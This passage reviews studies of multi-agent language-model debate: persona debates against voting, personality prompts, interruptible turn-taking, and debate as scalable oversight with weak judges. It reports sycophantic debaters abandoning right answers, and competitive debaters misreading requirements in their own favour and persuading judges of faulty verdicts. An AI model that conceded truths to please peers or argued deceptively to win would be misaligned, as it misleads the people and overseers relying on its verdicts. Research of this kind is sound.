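| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
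| Biographies | 54.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

Over the first four tests, debate without personas beat a single answer by 4.0 points, and adding personas reduced that lead by 2.5 points. The persona debates scored below the vote in every row.

Even without personas, debate didn't beat the vote. The two were statistically indistinguishable on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and the vote won by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly for reading. These figures include a correction for transcripts that exceeded the models' input limits. The vote had a big lead on biographies, partly because its score pooled the claims from nine biographies and the debate's score from only three. Debate initially seemed to lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that lead disappeared once every model had its full allowance for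 reasoning. The final scores were 54.3% for debate and 54.9% for the vote.

The debates corrected wrong answers in 7.6% of cases and made right answers wrong in 4.0%, a better balance than the martingale theorem predicts. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams made up of different models, average accuracy was 84.6% before the models read each other's answers, 87.2% after they read them once, and never above 87.5% after that.

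### Measuring how different the characters are

One plausible explanation for the loss is that the characters were too different to work together. To test this, the researchers needed a numerical measure of how much the members of a team differ.

They started with the way a model represents text internally, as a long list of numbers, or *vector*. For each persona, they gave the model the sentence "You are …" with the description filled in, and reduced its internal state to one vector of length 1. The *cosine similarity* of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A team's score, *D*, is the determinant of the table of similarities between its members. For two personas with similarity *c*,

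*D* = 1 − *c*².

Suppose, for illustration, that a financier and a budget auditor have a similarity of 0.9, and a financier and a Zen master have a similarity of 0.2. The first pair scores 0.19 and the second scores 0.96. For three personas with pairwise similarities *a*, *b* and *c*,

*D* = 1 + 2*abc* − *a*² − *b*² − *c*².

The score is 0.028 if all three similarities are 0.9, and 0.896 if all three are 0.2. A team of the financier, the auditor and the Zen master, with similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, scores only 0.182, because one pair of near-duplicates keeps the score low however unusual the third member is. Geometrically, *D* is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the three vectors, and the box is almost flat when two edges almost coincide.

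Fifty personas make 19,600 possible teams of three. For each model, the researchers scored how varied every team was, and the persona debates in the table above used the highest-scoring team. The score reflects differences as the debating model represents them, which may not be the differences a person would notice. Rankings from a separate model built for comparing sentences matched these scores only loosely, with a typical correlation of 0.29, although they also placed the high-scoring teams as more varied than the low-scoring ones.

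### Near-identical characters did the most damage

For each model, the researchers then built 11 teams, ranging from the lowest score to the highest. The lowest-scoring teams did worse than the highest-scoring ones. If differences within a team were the problem, the lowest-scoring teams should have done about as well as copies without personas. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with a debate without personas.

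| Test | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

The recovery between the two columns is modest, and accuracy was nearly flat along parts of the ladder. But the pattern rules out poor communication as the main cause, because the most similar teams had three characters who all judge everything by a single standard and should understand each other well.

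*Beyond Symmetric Agents* calls the loss a "persona tax", on the theory that playing any character uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. More capable models did lose less (rank correlation 0.46). Prompt length doesn't explain the loss, since every description had 11 to 19 words and length accounted for under 9% of the variation between personas. If so, varied characters would do a little better than similar ones because similar characters push all three copies towards the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove.

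Two of the study's own results don't fit this explanation well, so the loss is better established than the reason for it. First, the loss varied over a range of 21 points between individual personas, which is odd if it comes from playing a character and hardly depends on which one. Some of the descriptions almost require wrong answers. One is a contrarian "whose sole purpose is to argue the inverse of the majority opinion", and another is an infant who understands only basic sensations and needs. A model that plays those parts faithfully will do badly however much capacity it has. Second, copies with more varied personas didn't disagree more in the first round, though they probably would have if they were making more varied mistakes.

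The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Ministral-3-8B fell from 72% to 39% on CommonsenseQA when its copies got personas, and without that model the average loss on the test would be 3.1 points instead of 4.4. Phi-4, by contrast, improved on arithmetic from 66% to 93%. The set-ups also differed slightly in temperature, since every copy in the persona debates ran at 1.0, while the comparison copies ran at 0.5 to 1.0. In the voting control, a similar change in temperature moved average accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so it probably explains little of the loss.

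### How far the result reaches

The study included no two-persona debates, because its smallest team had three members, and it didn't assign sides to the debaters. Its personas, which included a pirate, are also a poor sample of what a developer would choose for an application such as a maths tutor. The researchers wrote 50 milder personas, such as a "meticulous analyst", but used them only for early calibration, so the study doesn't show whether a character that suits the task would help.

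The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and if the loss of accuracy shrinks as models become more capable, current leading models may lose very little. The largest model tested, Llama-4-Scout, provides slight evidence for this. Its persona debates beat its vote of nine by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA, though with 100 questions per test, those leads amount to four questions and two. Its persona debates lost to the vote by 94% to 96% on GSM8K and by 58.7% to 69.0% on biographies, so it isn't a clear exception.

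The study also tested teams of different models, whose members differed in more than their assigned characters. Across 80 teams of three models, debate got 88.4% of the questions right, and a vote over nine answers from the same three models got 89.4%. Some teams of weaker models beat their best member by more than 10 points on knowledge questions, but this happened more often with voting than with debate. Combining models with different abilities therefore helps, but the gain comes from counting their answers and seems to need no debate.

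### A stubborn personality as a remedy for speaking last

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) makes a better case for giving debaters a personality. The researchers studied debates in which agents speak in turn, so even in the first round, every agent after the first has read another's answer. Each debate had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, and ended with a majority vote after four rounds. The researchers tested ten such pairings, drawn from seven models, on 798 multiple-choice questions. Working alone, the weaker models got 41.3% right on average and the stronger ones 62.3%.

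Xu and colleagues measured the strong model's *influence* using debates that ended on one of the two different answers the models had given when working alone. Influence is the percentage of these debates that ended on the strong model's answer. It fell from 79.8% when the strong model spoke first to 58.8% when it spoke last, and the accuracy of the debate fell from 68.8% to 66.4%.

One question concerns how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small metal piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers that they base them on the shaft's diameter. In the debate, it first reads answers from two copies of a weaker model, which both choose the thickness of the key. It then chooses thickness too, without proposing shaft diameter, and all three stay wrong to the end.

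The proposed remedy is based on the Big Five, five traits that psychologists use to describe personality. A debater with low *agreeableness* was told to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". With that prompt, the strong model kept its answer about the shaft, and both weaker copies switched to that answer in the next round. The table shows the averages over all the pairings.

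| Arrangement | Strong model's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model last, no personalities | 58.8 | 66.4 |
| Strong model last and less agreeable | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Strong model last and more agreeable | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| Strong model last, weak models less agreeable | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| Strong model last and less agreeable, weak models more agreeable | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| Strong model first, no personalities | 79.8 | 68.8 |

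Making the strong model less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but letting it speak first raised accuracy more. An agreeable strong model did more damage than a less agreeable one did good, and the debate then did worse than the strong model alone. Making the weak copies more compliant gave the strong model more influence but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, presumably because the weak copies are sometimes right and stopped defending their answers.

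Personality may have little to do with this. The low-agreeableness prompt includes instructions on when the debater should change its answer, which a developer could give without mentioning personality. Xu and colleagues also tested a shorter prompt that only instructed the agent to assume low agreeableness, with GPT-4o mini as the weak model and Gemini 3 Flash as the strong one. Accuracy was 74.2% when the strong model had that prompt, compared with an average of 74.4% over the four tests for the same pair in the same order with no personality prompt. The trait by itself didn't help, though a single pair is thin evidence.

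The results for extraversion, meaning how assertively a debater presents its case, support the same conclusion. High extraversion lengthened the debaters' explanations and low extraversion shortened them, but either level reduced a side's influence by 3 to 4 points. Perhaps any personality prompt slightly weakens a debater, an effect that would be similar to the persona tax but milder. If so, the effect appears only in conversation, because the prompts hardly changed the models' accuracy when they worked alone, which averaged 47.3% without a personality and between 46.4% and 47.4% with one.

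The study has no voting control, so it can't show whether twelve turns of debate beat twelve independent answers from the strong model. It also doesn't show how large the effect would be in a two-agent debate. When the strong model speaks last in this study, it follows two opponents that usually agree with each other, so it may lose some of its influence because it is outnumbered. Some first-speaker bias probably remains with two debaters, though. In the affirmative-negative protocol, it would favour the affirmative side, which would undermine the purpose of having an opponent. Having both debaters answer before either reads the other's answer, as Du and colleagues did, avoids this problem in the first round.

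### Interruptions

Live Science's *Scientists made AI agents ruder* reports a much larger gain. According to the article, researchers in Japan gave agents Big Five personalities and let them interrupt each other, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 79.2% when one agent started with a wrong answer. These figures come from *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026), and they do not measure the effect of personality.

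In most debates, an agent publishes its whole message before anyone can reply, so an error in the first sentence may have a long and plausible explanation behind it by the time another agent gets to object. Kimura and colleagues reveal the message one sentence at a time instead. After each sentence:

1. Every listener privately writes down its thoughts, the answer it now favours, whether it wants to interrupt, and an urgency score from 0 to 9.
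2. If nobody wants to interrupt, the speaker's next sentence appears.
3. If somebody does, the listener with the highest urgency takes over, and the harness throws away the rest of the speaker's message.

The debate ends when the published sentences reach a fixed number of tokens, and the majority answer wins. The test used three agents and 1,000 MMLU questions. The researchers set the starting answers so that either one or two agents began with a wrong answer, and compared three ways of taking turns.

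| Starting answers | Fixed order | Most urgent agent speaks next | Interruptions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | 68.7 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| One right, two wrong | 37.2 | 43.7 | 49.5 |

The three conditions differ in who may speak and when. None of them compares agents with personalities to agents without them, so the rise from 68.7% to 79.2% would be a result about turn-taking even if all the agents had personalities. The prompt that Kimura and colleagues published for the listeners' decisions gives each agent a name but no traits. Live Science describes the same three conditions, so its account doesn't support its conclusion that "personality-driven" models were more accurate.

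The result is useful as evidence about turn-taking. The prompt instructs an agent to raise its urgency when it can correct an error in the latest sentence, or when its answer differs from the apparent majority's. This lets a lone dissenter speak next instead of waiting for a turn in a fixed order.

In the first row, a simple vote before any discussion would beat every debate format. When two of the three agents start with the right answer, the vote is always right, but even the best debate turned about a fifth of these questions from right to wrong. In the second row, the vote fails and the debate reaches the right answer on half of the questions. If the two wrong agents share the same wrong answer, these figures imply that an interruptible debate beats an immediate vote only when the majority starts out right on fewer than about 70% of the questions that split the group. For the fixed order,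 the threshold is about 54%. Interruptions also use more tokens than the token limit suggests, because the limit leaves out the private notes that every listener writes after every sentence.

### Arguing voices inside one model

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and its developers train it by rewarding correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these chains work partly because they resemble a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise. This may suggest that two agents with different characters would also reason better by debating each other.

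Kim and colleagues looked for the voices in chains of thought for 8,262 problems. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced these chains, as did ordinary models built on the same base models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked four kinds of conversational behaviour in each chain: asking a question and answering it, changing viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. It also estimated how many distinct perspectives the chain contained, and labelled remarks as agreeing, disagreeing, asking or informing, using a scheme designed for studying human groups. Its labels for the behaviours and remarks matched a human rater's fairly well, with an average agreement of 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

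On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupts its own reasoning with the objection that the compound is cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, produces no disagreements on the same problem and ends with a wrong answer, labelled a reasonable estimate. Among chains of similar length on the same problems, DeepSeek-R1's were 34.5 points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions and answers to them, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. The differences between QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart were even larger. These behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

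That is only a correlation, so the researchers also tested the effect of *steering* an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which means strengthening a chosen pattern in its internal activity while it writes. They chose a pattern that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation. Accuracy rose, partly because the model used strategies such as checking and backtracking more. A wider range of internal features linked to personality and expertise also became active. In a separate experiment, they trained two 3-billion-parameter models with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. The untuned model's reasoning began to include self-questioning and changes of viewpoint without prompting. Models first fine-tuned on reasoning written as a dialogue improved faster than those fine-tuned on monologues, especially early in training.

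None of this shows that two prompted agents would help. A "voice" here is a label a judge gives to a stretch of text, and a remark like "Wait, that's not a word" could be a second perspective or just a correction. Similarly, the gain in the steering result may come from surprise making the model check its last step, with the variety of personalities as a side effect.

The disagreement also comes from very different sources. Training rewarded the reasoning model for chains that ended in correct answers, which gave it an incentive to learn when an objection is useful. A persona prompt provides no such training. The voices in one chain can also use every step the model has written, while two separate agents usually exchange only their finished messages. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested that kind of exchange and found that the most effective method was to have a model reason at length on its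 own several times and take a vote on the answers.

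## Does telling debaters to disagree stop them from agreeing on errors?

Telling debaters to disagree changes what they write much more than what they answer. The instruction is meant to stop debaters from giving up right answers, which they often do without it. But in the main test comparing instructions, debaters told to win did much worse than debaters told to defend an answer and concede good points. Even the debaters told to concede good points didn't reliably beat one model working alone.

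### How debaters lose right answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran Du and colleagues' procedure with teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No agent had a persona or an assigned side. Each agent had two rounds to revise its first answer. The researchers repeated each 100-question test five times. The control was a majority vote over the first answers.

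Ten teams each took three tests, and debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. All ten teams lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Many of the drops are smaller than the margin of error, but some teams with a weak member lost a lot. Here are the percentages of correct answers for five of the teams before and after debate.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
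| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

The fourth team lost about 7 or 8 points on every test, even though its weakest model was outnumbered. More agents changed from right answers to wrong ones than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. When two debaters disagree, neither has anyone who shares its answer, although each faces only one opponent instead of two who support each other.

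*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) examines this more closely with logic puzzles. Each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). In one puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is truthful. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave, and a fourth character, Peter, is the spy.

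Three agents first assigned all the roles independently. They then discussed one character at a time, and each agent could revise its view of that character before moving on. A majority vote decided each character's role, with GPT-5 breaking ties. The share of completely correct solutions rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on four-character puzzles and from 3.3% to 36.0% on eight-character puzzles. These gains are large, but the study has no control in which a single agent works through the characters one by one, and GPT-5 is a stronger model than the debaters.

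Individual agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents corrected themselves 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini agents 30.0%, and agents using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure. Difficulty probably explains some of it too, since the characters most agents get wrong are also the hardest to work out.

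Agents rarely overturned a wrong majority, but these reversals had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy, especially on larger puzzles. That is the best argument for telling an agent to object, because these are the corrections an agreeable group is least likely to make.

### Counting flips in both directions

A debate can contain many real corrections and still achieve nothing. Suppose a debater answers 200 questions, and we compare its answers before and after the debate:

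| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Wrong before | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The debate corrected 30% of the wrong answers but made 20% of the right ones wrong, so accuracy stayed at 60%. Someone reading the transcripts would find 24 cases in which an argument fixed a mistake, and could easily conclude that the debate had improved accuracy.

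Let *a* be the accuracy before the debate, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, and *s* the share of right answers it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*,

and the debate helps only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 60% accuracy, the debater has to correct wrong answers at 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 90% accuracy, the ratio is 9. An opponent that objects to everything therefore does more harm as the first debater gets better, unless the first debater also gets better at telling bad objections from good ones.

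In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, three copies of Qwen3-4B debated their verdicts. A single copy was right 87.81% of the time, and the debate was right 87.04% of the time. When all three copies started with the correct verdict, the debate ended there. When they started out disagreeing, wrong reasoning persuaded a correct copy in 35–40% of cases. *SLMJury* attributes this to a step in which the copies critique the verdicts, which made the correct copy doubt its own. Asking debaters for more criticism can therefore lead them to agree on errors, which it is meant to prevent.

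Some of the answers that change during a debate would have changed without an opponent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that reconsidered alone with agents that saw only their peers' answers and agents that also saw the reasoning. In runs with GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agents that saw only the answers changed their own 46.85% of the time. In 55.1% of those cases, the agent had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same one. When agents had kept their answer after reconsidering alone, they switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time once they saw it. A table of answer changes in a debate therefore needs to be compared with one from a model that is simply asked again.

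### Hostile words and unchanged answers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a debater as sycophantic if it agrees too readily with another agent, putting harmony ahead of its job in the debate. The study used personas with different levels of sycophancy. According to Wynn and colleagues' summary of the results, agents disagreed less as debates went on, and this decline was correlated with worse performance. The correlation alone doesn't prove that agreeableness made performance worse.

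If agents change their answers just to agree with each other, reminding them that only the right answer counts might help. Wynn and colleagues told each agent that it would get a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximize the total. Flips from right to wrong didn't fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. Perhaps agents that give in usually do so because they judge the other argument to be better, in which case an incentive to be correct wouldn't stop them.

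Qian tested the more direct fix of changing the debaters' tone. The friendly instruction was to seek common ground and concede when the other side had a point. The hostile one was to stress-test each position and agree only for a substantive reason. The neutral tone had neither instruction. The debaters were Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Thinking Machines' Inkling, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. They discussed 50 survey questions about political and social opinions. For two-member debates, the first three columns of numbers show the percentage of replies that the debater labelled "strongly agree", and the last shows how often a debater changed its answer in a turn, averaged over all tones.

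| Debaters | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Models from one family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 5.2 |
| Models from different developers | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

The hostile instruction nearly eliminated strong agreement, but it didn't produce much opposition between copies of the same model. Under that instruction, copies still leaned towards agreeing in 71.3% of replies, compared with 46.0% for models from different developers. Counting three-member debates as well, only 9 of 7,797 replies expressed strong disagreement.

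In one exchange, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra agreed with Inkling's conclusion but attacked two of the reasons Inkling gave, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and kept its answer, so its argument improved but a score based on answers would show no effect.

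The last column of the table doesn't separate the tones, so it can't show whether debaters changed their answers more often after hostile turns. A second experiment comes closer to testing this. At 300 points in debates between different developers' models, Qian privately told one debater to argue against the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other debater, which didn't know about the instruction, leaned towards disagreeing in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% when the same debates ran naturally. But it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the natural debates.

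These results don't measure errors, because opinion questions have no right answers. They do show that telling a debater to disagree can greatly change the transcript while hardly changing the answers. A developer who counts objections to check that an opponent is working would find many here and overestimate the opponent's effect.

### Debaters who are told to win

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition itself is the problem. A debater told to win does best when the judge picks its side, whether or not that side is right. In the circle question from the first section, the debater defending 3 does better if it sounds confident and doesn't mention the weakness in its answer, which is that circle A also travels around B.

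Their theory treats this as *cheap talk*, in which the sender can say anything without penalty and wants something different from the receiver. Let *X*₀ be what the judge knows before the debate, and let *R*(*X*₀) be the lowest error rate a judge could achieve with that knowledge. The judge can always ignore the debate, so an ideal judge never does worse than *R*(*X*₀). But there is always an equilibrium in which both debaters write equally persuasive text regardless of the truth. The judge then learns nothing, so competition can't guarantee an error rate below *R*(*X*₀).

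In the collaborative alternative, each debater's payoff is how much its message informs the judge about the truth. If the messages contain any information that could change the verdict, an ideal judge now makes fewer errors. This result is nearly assumed, because the theory gives these debaters the goal of informing the judge. The theory also compares the worst equilibrium for competitive debaters with the best one for collaborative debaters, which favors collaboration. And an instruction in a prompt doesn't give a model a payoff. Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debate can be informative in practice, so the question is how models respond to each instruction.

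Their collaborative debaters still have opposite answers to defend, but the prompt also tells them to "adopt valid points". In each turn, a debater:

1. chooses two to four checks that would settle the question, and applies them to both sides;
2. supports its claims with exact quotations from the task's requirements;
3. states the opponent's strongest correct point, and either accepts it or explains its limits;
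4. names one way its own argument might fail, and gives its confidence.

The main test was to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. It used 140 responses for each of three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. The third method compared was consensus-seeking debate, which follows Du and colleagues. In the competitive and collaborative versions, a judge running on the same model as the first debater gave the verdict.

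The researchers scored each method with F2, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) with *recall* (the share of faulty responses that get flagged):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The score puts much more weight on recall than on precision. A detector with 50% precision and 80% recall scores 71, while one with 80% precision and 50% recall scores 54. The reported scores are averages over ten runs, with the first debater's model also acting as the judge.

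| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored 10 to 38 points below the better model alone. In the transcripts, debaters told to win misread the requirements in their own favour and called responses "fundamentally flawed" without good reason. Consensus-seeking debaters tended to repeat each other almost word for word. Collaborative debate scored highest of the debate formats for every pair of models, but GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small together still scored below GPT-4o-mini alone.

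### What the collaborative instruction adds

The small gains over a single model are less impressive than they look, because about 62% of the responses contained an error. A detector that flagged every response would score about 89, higher than any score in the table.

For the maths task, the verdicts in a single run can be worked out from its published scores. Of the 140 responses, 87 were faulty and 53 were sound. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B debated, and GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

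| Method | Faulty responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 94 |
| Competitive | 56 | 28 | 81 |
| Consensus-seeking | 86 | 48 | 91 |
| Collaborative | 87 | 48 | 92 |
| Flag everything | 87 | 53 | 87 |

Collaborative debate caught every faulty response, but it also flagged 48 of the 53 sound ones. GPT-4o-mini alone had a lower F2 score but gave more correct verdicts. On the answerability task, collaborative debate gave 89 correct verdicts and GPT-4o-mini alone gave 82, although flagging everything would have given 87.

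Competitive debate also gave the fewest correct verdicts on both tasks, so the damage from competition isn't an artefact of the scoring. It missed 31 of the 87 faulty maths responses, while GPT-4o-mini working alone missed 2. We'd expect this if debaters told to defend a bad response often succeed.

A test on GSM8K, scored by plain accuracy, shows the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B debated Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 4, 8 or 16 model calls. Competitive debate got 88.4%, 47.4% and 56.4% of the problems right, respectively, so it did much worse with the two larger budgets. Collaborative debate got 90.0%, 90.2% and 90.6%. Qwen alone, with the same numbers of calls, got 90.4%, 91.4% and 90.8%.

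Besides being told to collaborate, collaborative debaters skipped the debate whenever their first answers agreed, whereas competitive debaters argued about every response. When Chen and colleagues let competitive debaters skip the debate in the same way, competitive debate improved but still scored below collaborative debate for every pair.

They also removed the quotations, confidence ratings and self-criticism from the collaborative prompt. With Llama as the first debater and GPT-4o-mini as the second, the score fell from 86.2 to 85.6. In the main results for the same pair, competitive debate scored 80.2 and consensus-seeking debate 85.5. The paper compares the shortened prompt with much lower scores, 57.3 and 75.4, which don't match those results. Without the removed parts, the collaborative prompt loses almost all of its advantage over ordinary consensus-seeking debate, but it keeps most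 of its advantage over competitive debate, which probably does come from the instruction.

The benefit also seems to depend on having two different models. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone, but 80.9 in collaborative debate with a copy of itself and 61.2 in competitive debate. Most two-persona debates run on a single model, so this comparison is the most relevant to them, and it gives no reason to expect either instruction to help.

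### When an objection repairs an error

Telling a debater to object can only repair an error if the other debater, or the judge, can recognize a good objection. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments in some of their puzzle debates. Agents that followed the arguments it rated sound ended up right more than 90% of the time, while the rate for agents that didn't was mostly below 55%. The rater may have found correct arguments more convincing because it could solve the puzzles itself, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that weak models seldom escape a wrong majority.

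The objection also has to contain something the first debater lacked. In Qian's example, a debater changed its answer because its opponent pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first debater hadn't considered. Debaters with the same prompt and knowledge seldom have such a point to make, so Qian suggests giving them different information or tools rather than different ways of arguing. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

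Disagreement that arises naturally may be a better sign than disagreement debaters are told to produce. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, when the agents' first answers had no clear majority, teams got about 8.5 percentage points more of the characters right by the end, after adjusting for puzzle size, initial accuracy and other factors. Those agents disagreed because they had reasoned their way to different answers, whereas a debater told to disagree may have no reasoning behind its position.

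## Does hearing both sides help whoever has to decide?

People judge claims more accurately after reading a debate between two AI models. A single AI adviser that is wrong half the time doesn't help them on average. The gains from debate are modest, about 7 and 10 percentage points in the two main studies. AI models are less reliable judges, and some of them give worse answers after a debate than before it. Both studies measured the judge's decision, which can improve even if neither debater changes its answer.

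### Why a lie should lose

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which answer is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The circle question from the first section shows why this might be true. A debater defending the answer 3 eventually has to imply that the centre of circle A travels 6π*r*. Its opponent can point to that step, and a judge who couldn't have solved the problem can then settle the dispute just by seeing that A's centre is 4*r* from B's centre, not 3*r*.

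Quanta Magazine describes an early test with a picture of the number 5. One model argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker judge. After six rounds, the judge named the number correctly 89% of the time, compared with about 59% when the pixels were chosen at random.

The pixel game favors the truth because a debater can choose misleading pixels but can't invent any. When debaters use words, they can make up facts, and a judge who can't look them up must weigh one assertion against another. "AI Safety via Debate" also warns that people tend to believe what they want to hear, which might cancel the benefit of debate.

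### Evidence that only the debaters can see

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later experiments that used questions about a long text the judge couldn't read. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer such questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters access to the hidden text, and debate then worked better than *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer.

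Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage with AI debaters that were stronger than the judge and had information it lacked. According to the summary in *Arguing for the truth*, making these debaters more persuasive also made the judge better at finding the right answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that people judging such debates got up to 88% of the questions right. Experiments on these texts can also let debaters cite verified quotations, which, like the pixels, a debater can choose selectively but can't make up.

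Debate's advantage shrinks when the debaters have no private information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models in every role and compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate without private information didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

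Work from 2026 on weak judges suggests a similar condition. On code and logic tasks, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It may also matter whether the judge and debaters come from the same model family. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that its experiments only paired models from the same family. A judge from the same family might follow the debaters' arguments more easily, but it might also miss the same errors. The post's authors thought the second effect was more likely.

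### Two advisers or one

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a subject where many people have already made up their minds. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers took 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

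Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating. The judge then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that defended opposite answers or one copy that defended the correct answer about half the time. The models could cite web pages, some reliable and some not, but the judges couldn't read them. Each format had 448 sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the questioning.

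| Judges | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report the largest benefit for people with mainstream views, whose final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. About half of that gap arose because these people's scores fell with the single adviser. Debate itself improved scores by about 7 points for both mainstream people and sceptics. For sceptics, the final gap between the formats was 4.7 points, which isn't statistically significant.

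The comparison is probably biased somewhat towards debate, because the debate judges were more practised and more careful. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 people for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their accuracy before the debates was about the same as in the consultancy sessions, but careful readers may learn more from an argument.

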